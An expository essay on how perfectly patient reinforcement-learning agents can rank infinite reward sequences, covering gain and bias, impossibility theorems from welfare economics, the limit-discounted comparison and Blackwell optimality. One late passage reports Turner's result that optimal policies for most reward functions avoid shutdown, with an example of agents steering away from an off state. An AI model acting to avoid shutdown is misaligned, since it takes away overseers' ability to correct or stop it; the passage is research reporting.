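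Rescaling the discounted sum does not help, because multiplying it by (1−γ) keeps it bounded as γ approaches 1 but also removes the bias in the limit. Subtracting g/(1−γ) instead would isolate the bias but lose the gain.

### Why the ranking does not fit on the real line

Perhaps some less obvious formula could combine gain and bias into one real number. The following argument rules this out for every formula.

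For each number g from 0 to 1, take two reward sequences:

a_g = (g, g, g, ...) and b_g = (g+1, g, g, ...).

Both a_g and b_g have gain g, but b_g has an extra reward of 1 at the first step, so it ranks above a_g. If a real-valued function f represents the ranking, then f(b_g) is greater than f(a_g), and there is an interval of real numbers between them.

If g′ is larger than g, the sequence a_g′ has a higher gain than b_g, so it ranks higher and f(a_g′) is greater than f(b_g). The whole interval for g′ therefore lies above the whole interval for g, so no two of the intervals overlap.

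Every interval of real numbers contains a fraction, so we can choose one fraction from each. These fractions are all different, because the intervals do not overlap. But we can arrange all fractions in a list (first, second, third and so on), and Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers from 0 to 1. There are not enough fractions for all the intervals, so f cannot exist.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that lexicographic preferences in general have no real-valued utility function. The proof places no conditions on the function f, so it applies even if f is discontinuous or impossible to compute. It also doesn't depend on rewards that never settle, since every sequence it uses is constant from the second step.

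The problem remains even if the rewards can only be 0 or 1. For every g from 0 to 1, there is a sequence of zeros and ones with average g. Putting a 1 in front of it gives a better sequence than putting a 0 in front, but both have the same gain. These pairs can replace a_g and b_g in the proof.

A real-valued function can represent the agent's ranking if the sequences can be put in a list. We go through the list and give each new sequence a number between those of its nearest neighbours in the ranking so far. For example, a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so we can number them from worst to best. But these numbers only give an order, while an objective must also rank gambles by their expected value, and this can fail with just three sequences.

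### Why expected values fail

The standard theorem about expected values comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's preferences between gambles match the expected value of some real-valued function exactly when the preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
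- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers.
- **Continuity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

The limit-discounted comparison ranks A = (1, 1, 1, ...) above B = (1, 0, 0, ...) because A has a higher gain, and B above C = (0, 0, 0, ...) because B has a higher bias. A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has an expected reward of p at every step, so its expected discounted sum is p/(1−γ). The discounted sum of B is 1.

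An agent with a fixed γ is indifferent between the gamble and B when p = 1−γ. This break-even probability is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999, and it tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. But at p = 0 the gamble is just C, which is worse than B, and at any p above 0 the gamble beats B once the effective horizon is longer than 1/p steps. In the limit there is no break-even probability, so continuity fails.

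We can also show directly that no real-valued function has the right expected values. Suppose C scores 0 and A scores 1. The gamble then scores p, and B must score less than p for every positive p. B therefore scores at most 0, but it must score more than 0 because it is better than C.

The long-run average satisfies continuity here only because it gives B and C the same score, which makes the break-even probability 0. An agent that puts the long-run average first but also counts finite rewards, as patient agents do, has to violate continuity.

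### Which rewards the axioms allow

Two papers apply these axioms to reinforcement learning. They both assume continuity but treat agents that do not discount very differently.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) considers preferences over prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy for the entire infinite future, so it includes everything that might happen, not just what does happen. Pitis uses prospects because a single infinite trajectory might pass close to a dangerous region without entering it, and we may need to know what the agent would have done there to judge how good the trajectory was.

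The first four of Pitis's seven axioms are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between two policies that produce the same random process from the same state. The sixth, dynamic consistency, says that taking an action does not change the agent's preference between plans for what to do afterwards. From these six, Pitis derives the equation

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(next state, Π),

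where U is the agent's utility, Π is the policy it follows after taking action a in state s, R is a reward and Γ is a discount factor that can depend on the state and the action.

Suppose an agent follows policy Π for n steps and then switches to another policy forever. The seventh axiom, horizon continuity, requires the utility of this plan to approach the utility of following Π forever as n grows. The distant future therefore counts for less and less. Γ can be above 1 for some actions, but in a world with finitely many states, and under a mild technical condition, the accumulated discount factor must approach zero under every stationary policy.

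The average reward violates horizon continuity. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 or 0 at each step. If it takes the 1 for n steps and the 0 forever after, its average is 0, however large n is, but if it takes the 1 forever, its average is 1. Where they exist, averages do satisfy the other six axioms. They also satisfy Pitis's equation, with R = 0 and Γ = 1 everywhere, because the average of a future doesn't depend on its first reward. The equation alone therefore doesn't guarantee that R is useful to the agent.

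Pitis's axioms thus exclude average reward, which violates horizon continuity, and the ranking by gain and then bias, which violates ordinary continuity. Pitis describes horizon continuity as a mild form of impatience that keeps near-term outcomes meaningful against an infinite future. That is a reasonable demand on many agents, but the axiom assumes long-run discounting and is not an argument for it. Someone who thinks a perfectly patient agent is rational has no reason to accept it.

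Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, do allow agents that do not discount. They examine the computer scientist Richard Sutton's hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Their agent has preferences over gambles between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions.

Temporal γ-indifference is a fifth axiom, added to the usual four. Each possible step t (an observation and an action) has a number γ(t) from 0 to 1. Putting t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by γ(t). The axiom expresses this through gambles. For example, if γ(t) = 1 and a fair coin decides which of two histories the agent gets, the agent doesn't mind which of them has the extra step in front.

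Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they match the expected value of a utility function u with

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is a reward that depends only on the step t, and h is the rest of the history. If γ(t) is 1 for every step, the utility of a history is simply its total reward.

Bowling and colleagues compare policies that run forever by looking at their first n steps. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some n onwards, the agent finds its first n steps at least as good. They prove that without discounting, the policy with the higher average reward is preferred, because its total eventually stays ahead. If the averages are equal and each policy's accumulated surplus over that average converges, the policy with the higher bias is preferred.

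Continuity holds in this framework because it applies only to finite histories. After n steps, the sequences A, B and C from the previous example have totals of n, 1 and 0, so a gamble between A and C breaks even with B when the probability of A is 1/n. But one policy ranks above another only if it does better for all large n. A gamble that gives A with probability p > 0 beats B once n is larger than 1/p, and with p = 0 it loses, so the infinite sequences still have no break-even probability. Every finite history has a utility, but the framework does not give each policy a number that determines how it ranks.

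Completeness also fails for policies. In Jonsson's example, the total of u minus the total of v is 2−c after an odd number of steps and −c after an even number. If c is between 0 and 2, neither policy stays ahead, so comparing totals does not rank them. Discounting agents with γ close to 1 do have a preference, except at c = 1 in the limit. Bowling and colleagues say that their rule is only one simple way to deal with infinite sequences. Averaging the totals over time would settle this case. But because their rule leaves some policies unranked, their theorem, which is about a real-valued reward for each step, does not provide a real-valued objective for an undiscounted agent's whole future.

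### Can the agent do without continuity?

A patient agent arguably doesn't need to satisfy continuity, because an agent that puts one goal strictly before another can still be consistent. The other three axioms rule out gaps and inconsistencies in an agent's preferences, while continuity requires the agent to accept a small enough risk of losing any good thing in exchange for a better one.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, a list of numbers can represent them. The agent compares the expected value of the first number, then that of the second if the first is tied, and so on. Gain and bias form such a list for gambles between sequences that have both. The agent compares expected gain first and uses expected bias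 to break ties.

Gain and bias also fit the form that Shakerinava and colleagues derive for rewards over time. Putting a reward r in front of a sequence with gain g and bias h leaves the gain at g and changes the bias to h + r − g. In their notation, the new list is a reward vector plus a matrix times the old list:

(g, h) → (0, r) + (g, h − g).

Both diagonal entries of the matrix are 1, so neither number shrinks with delay. Their theorem that some stationary policy is best from every state requires diagonal entries below 1, which is a form of discounting, so it doesn't apply to this agent. Other results do show that finite MDPs have suitable policies. Their framework also starts from finite sequences of events, while gain is a property of infinite ones.

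Shakerinava and colleagues are mainly interested in safety. They consider an outcome so bad that the agent prefers any gamble that rules it out to any gamble with some chance of it. A designer might choose this priority to keep a robot from injuring people, for instance. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such objectives are suitable only if the goals can't be traded off against each other.

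Every discounting agent trades gain off against bias, and accepts a permanent loss of up to (1−γ) per step in return for a single reward of 1 now. Only in the limit, as γ approaches 1, can no finite increase in bias make up for a lower gain. Suppose an agent can have either an extra reward of 1 on each of the next million steps, or a one-in-a-billion chance of an extra 0.001 at every step forever. An agent that ranks lexicographically, with gain first, takes the gamble. A discounting agent does so only if its effective horizon is longer than about 10¹⁸ steps, or some 30 billion years at one step per second. The lexicographic ranking is therefore a poor guide to such choices for any realistic horizon.

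The ranking also uses bias only to break exact ties in expected gain, so a difference in gain of even 10⁻¹² overrides any difference in bias. Such ties are rare when an agent is uncertain about its world. They do occur in worlds where the agent can recover from every mistake, because its early choices then don't change the best average it can attain. In those worlds, bias decides between the tied policies, as in Jonsson's example.

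We can also avoid the impossibility by using a number system larger than the reals. A single utility function can represent lexicographic orders if its values come from such a system, for example one with the infinitely large numbers of nonstandard analysis (Rizza 2015). If ω is infinitely large, we can score a sequence with gain g and bias h as gω + h. A sequence with higher gain then always scores higher, whatever the biases, because ω times any positive real number is larger than every real number.

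This score arises naturally from discounting when γ is infinitely close to 1, as in Khan and Stinchcombe's version of the limit. Then 1/(1−γ) is infinitely large and can serve as ω, and the unscaled discounted sum is gω + h, apart from an infinitely small remainder. Multiplying by (1−γ) and rounding to the nearest real number gives the gain and deletes the bias. So only the requirement that the score be a real number rules out using a single one. The larger number system expresses the same preferences, including the preference for the one-in-a-billion gamble, so the agent is no more willing to trade gain for bias.

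Even two numbers, gain and bias, are not enough for all bounded reward sequences that have an average. Let the reward at step t be 1/√t. The total after n steps is roughly 2√n, so the average tends to 0, but the total grows without limit, so the bias is not finite. The discounted sum is roughly proportional to the square root of the effective horizon. A sufficiently patient agent therefore prefers this sequence to any single bonus, however large, but prefers any steady positive reward, however small, to this sequence, so the sequence belongs on a separate level between gain and bias.

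Other powers of t give further levels. Rewards of 1/tᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, have an average of 0 and an infinite total. In the limit, the agent always prefers the sequence with the smaller a, even if it has only a tiny chance of getting it. There are infinitely many levels, so no finite list of expected values can represent the limit-discounted comparison on all these sequences. A stationary policy in a finite MDP can't produce any of these sequences, which is why gain and bias capture much more of the comparison there.

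## Can any rule compare all reward sequences without favouring earlier ones?

A patient agent might need only a complete ranking of reward sequences, rather than a number for each one. In a complete ranking, for any two sequences, either one is better or they tie. Complete rankings that count every reward and treat all steps equally exist, but nobody can write one down, so any explicit rule with these properties leaves some pairs unranked.

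### Two conditions for a patient ranking

Most of the work on this question comes from welfare economics, where each number in a sequence is the welfare of one generation. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting the welfare of later generations was "ethically indefensible". Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, points out that the conditions economists use for fairness between generations also describe a perfectly patient agent:

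- **Strong Pareto:** if u gives more than v at some step and less at none, u is better than v.
- **Anonymity:** swapping the rewards at any two steps gives an equally good sequence.

A fully patient agent has good reason to accept both Strong Pareto and Anonymity. If it violated Strong Pareto, it would sometimes see no benefit in an extra reward that didn't reduce any other reward. If it violated Anonymity, it would have preferences about timing alone, such as caring whether a reward came at step 3 or step 8.

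Discounting with a fixed γ above 0 satisfies Strong Pareto but not Anonymity, because (1, 0, 0, ...) scores higher than (0, 1, 0, ...). The long-run average satisfies Anonymity but not Strong Pareto, because changing a single reward doesn't affect it. The limit-discounted comparison satisfies both. Moving a reward of 1 from the first step to the second lowers the discounted sum by 1−γ, which goes to 0 as γ approaches 1.

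Anonymity covers every rearrangement of finitely many steps, because repeated swaps can produce any of them. It can't be extended to all rearrangements of infinitely many steps, because some of these turn a sequence with a reward of 1 on every second step and 0 elsewhere into one with a 1 only on every fourth step. The extended rule would rank the two sequences equally, but Strong Pareto ranks the second lower.

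The two conditions rank (0, 3, 1, 1, ...) above (2, 0, 1, 1, ...), because swapping the first two rewards of the first sequence gives (3, 0, 1, 1, ...), which has a larger first reward than (2, 0, 1, 1, ...) and is otherwise the same. They do not determine whether (3, 0, 0, 0, ...) is better than (1, 1, 0, 0, ...), or whether (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) is better than (0, 2, 0, 2, ...). A complete ranking must order all such pairs consistently.

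### Neither continuity nor numbers

*The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) proves the first impossibility result, that no complete and transitive ranking satisfies Strong Pareto, Anonymity and a continuity condition. This condition concerns small changes in rewards, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which concerns gambles. The distance between two sequences is the largest difference between their rewards at any one step. If a series of sequences gets arbitrarily close to w, and each is at least as good as v, then w must be at least as good as v.

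The continuity condition is easy to doubt. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, calls it rather technical and notes that it depends on how we measure the distance between sequences. If the distance between every pair of different sequences is 1, every ranking is continuous.

Because Diamond's condition rules out sudden jumps, we can also use it to turn a complete ranking into a score. If all rewards are between 0 and 1, every sequence ranks between a steady 0 and a steady 1. By continuity, some steady reward is exactly as good as the sequence, and by Strong Pareto there is only one, so its level can serve as the sequence's score.

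In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no real-valued function, continuous or not, can represent a ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and Anonymity. The interval argument that rules out a score for gain and bias also works here, with different pairs of sequences. Suppose the fractions between 0 and 1 are listed in some order. For each number g between 0 and 1, let a_g have a reward of 1 at step n if the nth fraction is below g, and 0 otherwise. Let b_g be the same sequence with its first 0 changed to a 1, which makes it better than a_g by Strong Pareto. If g′ is larger than g, then a_g′ has all the ones of a_g and infinitely many more. Anonymity lets us move the extra 1 in b_g to one of those additional steps without changing its rank, so a_g′ is better than b_g by Strong Pareto. Each g therefore needs its own interval of scores, separate from all the others, but the real line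 can hold only countably many such intervals and there are uncountably many values of g.

### A ranking that exists but cannot be written down

Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying Strong Pareto and Anonymity exist if we require neither continuity nor a score. He started with the incomplete ranking that the two conditions determine and extended it using a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930. The method is to pick an unranked pair, rank it either way, add everything that follows by transitivity, and move on to the next pair. There are too many pairs to list, so the proof needs the axiom of choice.

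*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) gives another such ranking, using the ultrafilters that also produce generalised limits. It ranks u at least as high as v if the total of the first n rewards of u is at least that of v for a set of n that the ultrafilter counts as large. Swapping two rewards changes only finitely many of these totals, so Anonymity holds. Increasing a reward raises every total from that step on, so Strong Pareto holds too. After every odd step, (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) is ahead of (0, 2, 0, 2, ...), and after every even step they are level. The first sequence therefore ranks higher if the ultrafilter counts the set of odd numbers as large, and the two tie if it counts the set of even numbers as large, but nobody can specify the whole ultrafilter.

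Zame and Lauwers independently proved that every complete ranking of this kind has the same defect. Zame's proof is easiest to follow when all rewards are 0 or 1. Let fair coin tosses determine every reward in two sequences, u and v, and suppose that the event "u is better than v" has a probability. Rearranging finitely many rewards within u or v doesn't affect which one is better, so by the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law this probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, "v is better than u" has the same probability. They can't both have probability 1, so both have probability 0, and u and v tie with probability 1.

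We can therefore fix some sequence w with which a random sequence ties with probability 1. Reversing the first toss of the random sequence changes its first reward from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The new sequence is just as random as the old one, so it also ties with w with probability 1. But by Strong Pareto, one of the two sequences is strictly better than the other, so they can't both tie with w. This contradiction means that the event has no probability.

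Mathematicians call such an event non-measurable. The axiom of choice implies that non-measurable sets exist, but in 1970 Robert Solovay built a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The model keeps a weaker axiom, dependent choice, which allows infinitely many choices made one after another and is enough for nearly all of classical analysis. No complete ranking in Solovay's model satisfies both Strong Pareto and Anonymity. Zame also shows that, even with the full axiom of choice, the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove that any particular formula defines such a ranking.

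Ignoring improvements in single rewards doesn't help either. Lauwers requires a strict preference only when a sequence improves at infinitely many steps, and still finds that a complete ranking of sequences of zeros and ones can be proved to exist but can't be described explicitly.

Zame wrongly claimed that any ranking that satisfies Anonymity must leave almost all pairs without a strict preference. Greinecker and Nielsen published a correction, also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, in which they describe a complete ranking that has a strict preference in almost every pair. They confirm that the error doesn't affect Zame's other theorems, whose proofs begin by assuming that the relevant probabilities exist.

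### What an agent can compute

A designer can have any two of completeness, Strong Pareto and Anonymity, but not all three in an explicit rule.

| Rule | Complete | Strong Pareto | Anonymity | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value with a fixed γ above 0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Lower-limit average | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Limit-discounted comparison | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ultrafilter ranking of totals | yes | yes | yes | no |

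Even an explicit rule may be impossible for a program to carry out. Suppose a program compares two sequences by reading their rewards, and must eventually stop and give an answer. If both sequences are all zeros, it reports a tie after reading some number N of rewards from each. It would report the same tie if one sequence had a 1 at step N+1, which violates Strong Pareto.

No program can correctly compare every pair of reward sequences, even when it is given a formula for each one. For any computer program, there is a sequence whose reward is 1 at the step on which that program halts and 0 at every other step. This sequence is better than a sequence of zeros exactly when the program halts. A program that could compare every pair of sequences would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

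Discounting agents can't make perfect comparisons either, but they can make approximate ones. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the first N determine the discounted value to within γᴺ, so a large enough N leaves only near-ties undecided. A patient agent has no such bound on its error, because later rewards can outweigh any finite number of earlier ones.

Even an infinitely fast computer wouldn't solve the problem raised by Zame and Lauwers's theorems. The designer would still have to specify which complete ranking the computer should use, and couldn't do so with a formula that provably meets the conditions.

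### The limit-discounted comparison

Jonsson and Voorneveld give up completeness and keep the other two conditions. Their rule is the limit-discounted comparison. Besides Strong Pareto, they base it on two properties:

- **Additivity:** adding the same sequence to both u and v does not change how they compare.
- **Compensation Principle:** if u has a long-run average, putting that average in front of u as an extra first reward gives an equally good sequence.

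The Compensation Principle generalises the price of delay for (2, 0, 2, 0, ...), which is 1. Jonsson and Voorneveld defend the choice of the average with a condition called Stationarity, which requires that putting the same reward in front of two sequences leaves their comparison unchanged. Suppose a reward of c makes up for delaying (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) by one step. By Stationarity, a second c makes up for a second step of delay, so

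(c, c, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) is as good as (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...).

The two sequences agree from the third step on. Strong Pareto, Anonymity and Additivity together imply that sequences differing at only finitely many steps must be ranked by their totals over those steps. So 2c must equal 2, and c is 1. The same argument gives the average for any sequence that eventually repeats a pattern.

Jonsson and Voorneveld's main theorem covers pairs of reward sequences u and v whose difference u−v either has a convergent sum or eventually repeats a pattern. Every transitive ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, Additivity and the Compensation Principle orders these pairs the same way as the limit-discounted comparison.

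To see why, let s be the sequence of running totals of u−v, and suppose that s is bounded and has a long-run average s̄. Each reward in u−v is the change in the running total, so

u − v = s − (0, s),

where (0, s) is s with a 0 in front. By Additivity, comparing u with v is the same as comparing s with (0, s). By the Compensation Principle, s is as good as (s̄, s). We are left with (s̄, s) and (0, s), which differ only at the first step, so by Strong Pareto u is better if s̄ is positive and worse if it is negative. Frobenius's theorem gives s̄ as the limit of the discounted sum of u−v, which is what the limit-discounted comparison uses.

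For example, (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) minus (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) is (2, −2, 2, −2, ...), with running totals of 2, 0, 2, 0, and so on. These totals average 1, so the first sequence is better. If the difference eventually repeats a pattern whose average isn't zero, the running totals grow without limit, and the sequence with the higher average is better.

A preference for (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) over (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) may look like a bias towards earlier rewards. Some economists therefore want a stronger form of Anonymity that allows swapping steps 1 and 2, steps 3 and 4, and so on, all at once. The two sequences would then be equally good. Lauwers shows that this stronger form conflicts with Strong Pareto and Stationarity.

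If (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) tie, then by Stationarity they still tie with a 0 in front of each, so (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) ties with (0, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...). By transitivity, (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) then ties with (0, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...), although it gives 2 more at the first step and the same at every other. The agent has to give up one of the three conditions, and the stronger Anonymity seems the easiest to reject. The running total of (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) is higher than that of (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) after every odd step and equal after every even step, so an agent can prefer it without giving later rewards less weight.

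### Overtaking and catching-up

Two older rules compare running totals. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion of 1965 ranks u at least as good as v if, from some step onwards, u's total is never below v's. Bowling and colleagues use a rule of this kind for policies. David Gale's catching-up criterion of 1967 also allows u's total to fall below v's, provided the shortfall shrinks to zero.

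| First sequence | Second sequence | Overtaking | Catching-up | Limit-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) | the same, one step later | first | tie | tie |
| 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, ..., otherwise 0 | the same, one step later | first | first | tie |
| (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) | (0.5, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) | unranked | unranked | first |

In the first row, both sequences total 1, but the delayed one is always slightly behind. The first therefore ranks higher under overtaking, however small the gap becomes. In the second row, the first sequence is ahead by 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and level at all others. The share of steps on which it is ahead shrinks to zero, so its average lead is zero in the limit and the pair ties under the limit-discounted comparison. The third row is Jonsson's delay example with c = 0.5, where neither sequence stays ahead and the ranking depends only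 on the average lead.

Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that whenever the overtaking or catching-up criterion ranks u at least as high as v, the limit-discounted comparison does too. This comparison therefore ranks every pair that they rank, and it also ranks some that they don't, but it can turn one of their strict preferences into a tie.

Taking the limit is essential to satisfy Anonymity. Another possible rule ranks u above v if every agent with γ above some threshold prefers u. Zame lists this among the rules that treat all steps equally, but it doesn't satisfy Anonymity. It ranks (1, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, ...), because every discounting agent values the first at 1 and the second at γ, which is less than 1. The difference, 1 − γ, disappears only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

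### A pair that the comparison cannot rank

The limit-discounted comparison cannot rank the block sequence against a steady 0.5, because the preference between them keeps reversing as the discount factor approaches 1. Jonsson and Voorneveld show that it also fails to rank some sequences that have a long-run average.

In their example, the agent receives 1 at step 4 and −1 at step 6, then 1 at step 12 and −1 at step 24. In general, it receives 1 at step 2·k! and −1 at step (k+1)!, for k = 2, 3, 4, .... All other rewards are 0. The alternative sequence has a reward of r at the first step and 0 afterwards. Both sequences have a long-run average of 0.

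The running total of the first sequence is 1 while the agent holds the reward and 0 otherwise. These running totals form the factorial sequence of Bishop and colleagues, whose scaled discounted value has a lower limit of 3/4 and an upper limit of 1 as γ approaches 1. The discounted sum of a sequence equals the scaled discounted value of its running totals, so the first sequence is worth between about 3/4 and 1 to a very patient agent, depending on its γ. If r is 0.9, the agent's preference reverses repeatedly as γ approaches 1, and the limit-discounted comparison ranks neither sequence higher. The two sequences have the same gain, but the first sequence's bias is undefined because its surplus does not converge.

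### Is it enough in practice?

The forum essay *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* argues that the limit-discounted comparison may nevertheless be all we "practically" need. It relies on Jonsson's result that the rule can compare any two reward sequences that come from stationary policies in a finite MDP. The essay suggests that a person, having finitely many neurons, can be in only finitely many states in any period of time. Earlier criteria such as overtaking could not rank some simple pairs, and there was no reason to think that a decision-maker would never face those pairs.

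The block sequence gives this argument some support because producing it requires unlimited memory. In a world with one state, the agent has to count ever longer blocks. An agent with finitely many memory states can't do that in any finite world, because its memory and the world together form one larger finite system. But the number of neurons limits only the agent. If the world has infinitely many states, it can produce rewards in ever longer blocks however simple the agent is.

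The essay mentions other gaps. An MDP's payoffs stay fixed, whereas we may learn that some states are better or worse than we thought, and there is always some chance that the world isn't a finite MDP at all. One hope in the essay is that this rule, or a similar one, can compare any two sequences that a computer can generate. Jonsson and Voorneveld's example shows that the limit-discounted comparison can't, since a few lines of code can generate both of the example's sequences.

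One commenter objects that the rule ignores everything after an effective horizon, a property economists call a dictatorship of the present. An agent following the rule could choose a sequence that is slightly better up to that horizon and much worse forever after.

The objection is correct for any fixed γ. Suppose one sequence gives 0.01 for the first 1,000 steps and 0 afterwards, and another gives 0 for the first 1,000 steps and 1 afterwards. At γ = 0.99, the first is worth 0.01 and the second only 0.00004, so the agent gives up a permanent reward of 1 for a brief reward of 0.01.

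The essay's author replies that this doesn't hold for the limit. An agent prefers the second sequence once its effective horizon exceeds about 217 steps. If the first phase lasts a million steps instead, the horizon has to exceed about 217,000 steps. But gain takes priority in the limit-discounted comparison, so the second sequence ranks higher however long the delay.

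## Does one discount factor suffice when the world has finitely many states?

In any finite MDP, some policy is best for every agent whose discount factor γ exceeds some threshold below 1. All sufficiently patient agents can therefore act alike in that MDP, even though no number or explicit complete ranking captures their preferences over all reward sequences. But the threshold differs between MDPs and can be arbitrarily close to 1.

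### Blackwell's theorem

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives a proof based on counting how often the ranking of policies changes as γ rises.

The discounted sum of a stationary policy from any state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected discounted sum from the next state. This gives one linear equation per state. In the world that alternates between rewards of 2 and 0, the equations are v_A = 2 + γv_B and v_B = γv_A, so v_A = 2/(1−γ²). The solution is always a ratio of two polynomials in γ.

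The difference between two policies' discounted sums from the same state is also a ratio of polynomials in γ. Unless this difference is zero for every γ, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ, because a nonzero polynomial has finitely many zeros. Which policy has the larger sum can therefore change only finitely many times as γ goes from 0 to 1.

With n states and k actions in each, there are kⁿ deterministic stationary policies, so there are also finitely many crossings in total. Let γ̄ be the last crossing below 1. For each γ, some deterministic stationary policy is best from every state, even against policies that use the whole history. If such a policy is best at some γ above γ̄, no other can overtake it at a higher γ, because there are no crossings left, so it is Blackwell-optimal.

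This argument does not apply to the block sequence, because the sequence's discounted value is not a ratio of polynomials. No stationary policy in a finite MDP can produce the sequence.

As γ increases, the best policy can change many times before it settles. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct a world in which the better of two policies switches at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the same method works for longer lists. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. The other gives a fixed series of rewards, whose discounted sum is a polynomial in γ. We can choose the rewards so that this polynomial equals 1 at exactly these four values. A designer who finds the same best policy at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 therefore can't conclude that it stays best as γ approaches 1.

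A Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises average reward. When γ is above the threshold, the policy's scaled discounted value is at least as high as that of any other stationary policy, and as γ approaches 1, each policy's scaled value tends to its average reward.

### The levels between average and Blackwell optimality

A policy that maximises average reward need not be Blackwell-optimal, because the average ignores any finite gain or loss.

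In 1969, Arthur Veinott introduced a series of criteria that lead from average optimality to Blackwell optimality. A policy is optimal at level d, where d = −1, 0, 1, 2, ..., if for every rival and every starting state the lower limit of

(discounted sum of the policy − discounted sum of the rival) / (1−γ)ᵈ

as γ approaches 1 is at least zero. At level −1, the division amounts to multiplying by 1−γ, which leaves only the average. Level 0 applies the limit-discounted comparison to policies, so it ranks them by gain and then bias. Each higher level magnifies differences that vanish at the level below.

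| Level | Better sequence | Worse sequence | Difference in discounted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, 1, 1, ...) | (1000, 0, 0, ...) | 1/(1−γ) − 1000 |
| 0 | (2, 0, 0, ...) | (1, 0, 0, ...) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, ...) | (0, 1, 0, ...) | 1−γ |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...) | (0, 2, 0, 0, ...) | (1−γ)² |

Each pair in the table ties at all lower levels. For example, the last two sequences both have an average of 0 and a total of 2, and their rewards arrive at the same time on average, so only the squared term separates them.

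A policy is Blackwell optimal exactly when it is optimal at every level. In a finite MDP, checking finitely many levels is enough, because two ratios of polynomials of limited degree must be identical if enough terms of their expansions agree. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, cite Veinott's result that level n−2 is enough for n states. They show that in deterministic worlds with whole-number rewards of at most W, a level on the order of √(n log W) is enough.

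From level 1 upwards, the criteria favour earlier rewards and so violate Anonymity. Blackwell optimality therefore includes a preference for earlier rewards, but this only matters when choosing between policies with the same gain and bias. Someone who wants an agent with no preference about timing has a reason to stop at level 0.

The differences between these criteria matter less for where an agent ends up. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that, under fairly broad conditions, most reward functions for an MDP have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown.

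Suppose one action switches an agent off permanently, while ten others each lead to a different state where the agent stays forever. If we draw the rewards of these eleven final states independently from the same continuous distribution, the off state has the highest reward with probability 1/11. Otherwise, average-optimal and Blackwell-optimal agents both avoid shutdown.

More generally, a deterministic stationary policy in a deterministic world ends in a cycle of states. For almost all reward functions, no two cycles through different sets of states have the same average reward. From a given start, all average-optimal policies of this kind must then end up in the same set of states as the Blackwell-optimal ones, but they can take different routes there. An average-optimal agent may pass up a large reward on the way, or take a detour that loses reward, because neither changes its average.

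### How close to 1 does γ have to be?

Suppose an agent can have either 100 now and nothing afterwards, or 0 now and 0.01 at every later step. The discounted sum of the second option is 0.01γ/(1−γ), which exceeds 100 only if

γ > 10000/10001,

or about 0.99990001. The agent needs an effective horizon of more than 10,001 steps, although its only decision takes effect after one step.

An agent offered either a payment of A now or a reward of b at every later step refuses the payment when its discount factor γ exceeds A/(A+b). If A is 100, reducing b from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises this threshold from 10000/10001 to 1000000/1000001. A designer therefore can't choose one γ below 1 that works for every b, because the agent will take the payment if b is small enough, even though every sufficiently patient agent would refuse it.

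Agents above the threshold share a best policy in the original world, but their objectives still differ. An agent with an effective horizon of 20,000 steps values the stream of later rewards at about 200, and one with a horizon of 1,000,000 steps values it at about 10,000, so both turn down the 100. If the offer rises to 1,000, the first agent accepts it and the second still refuses.

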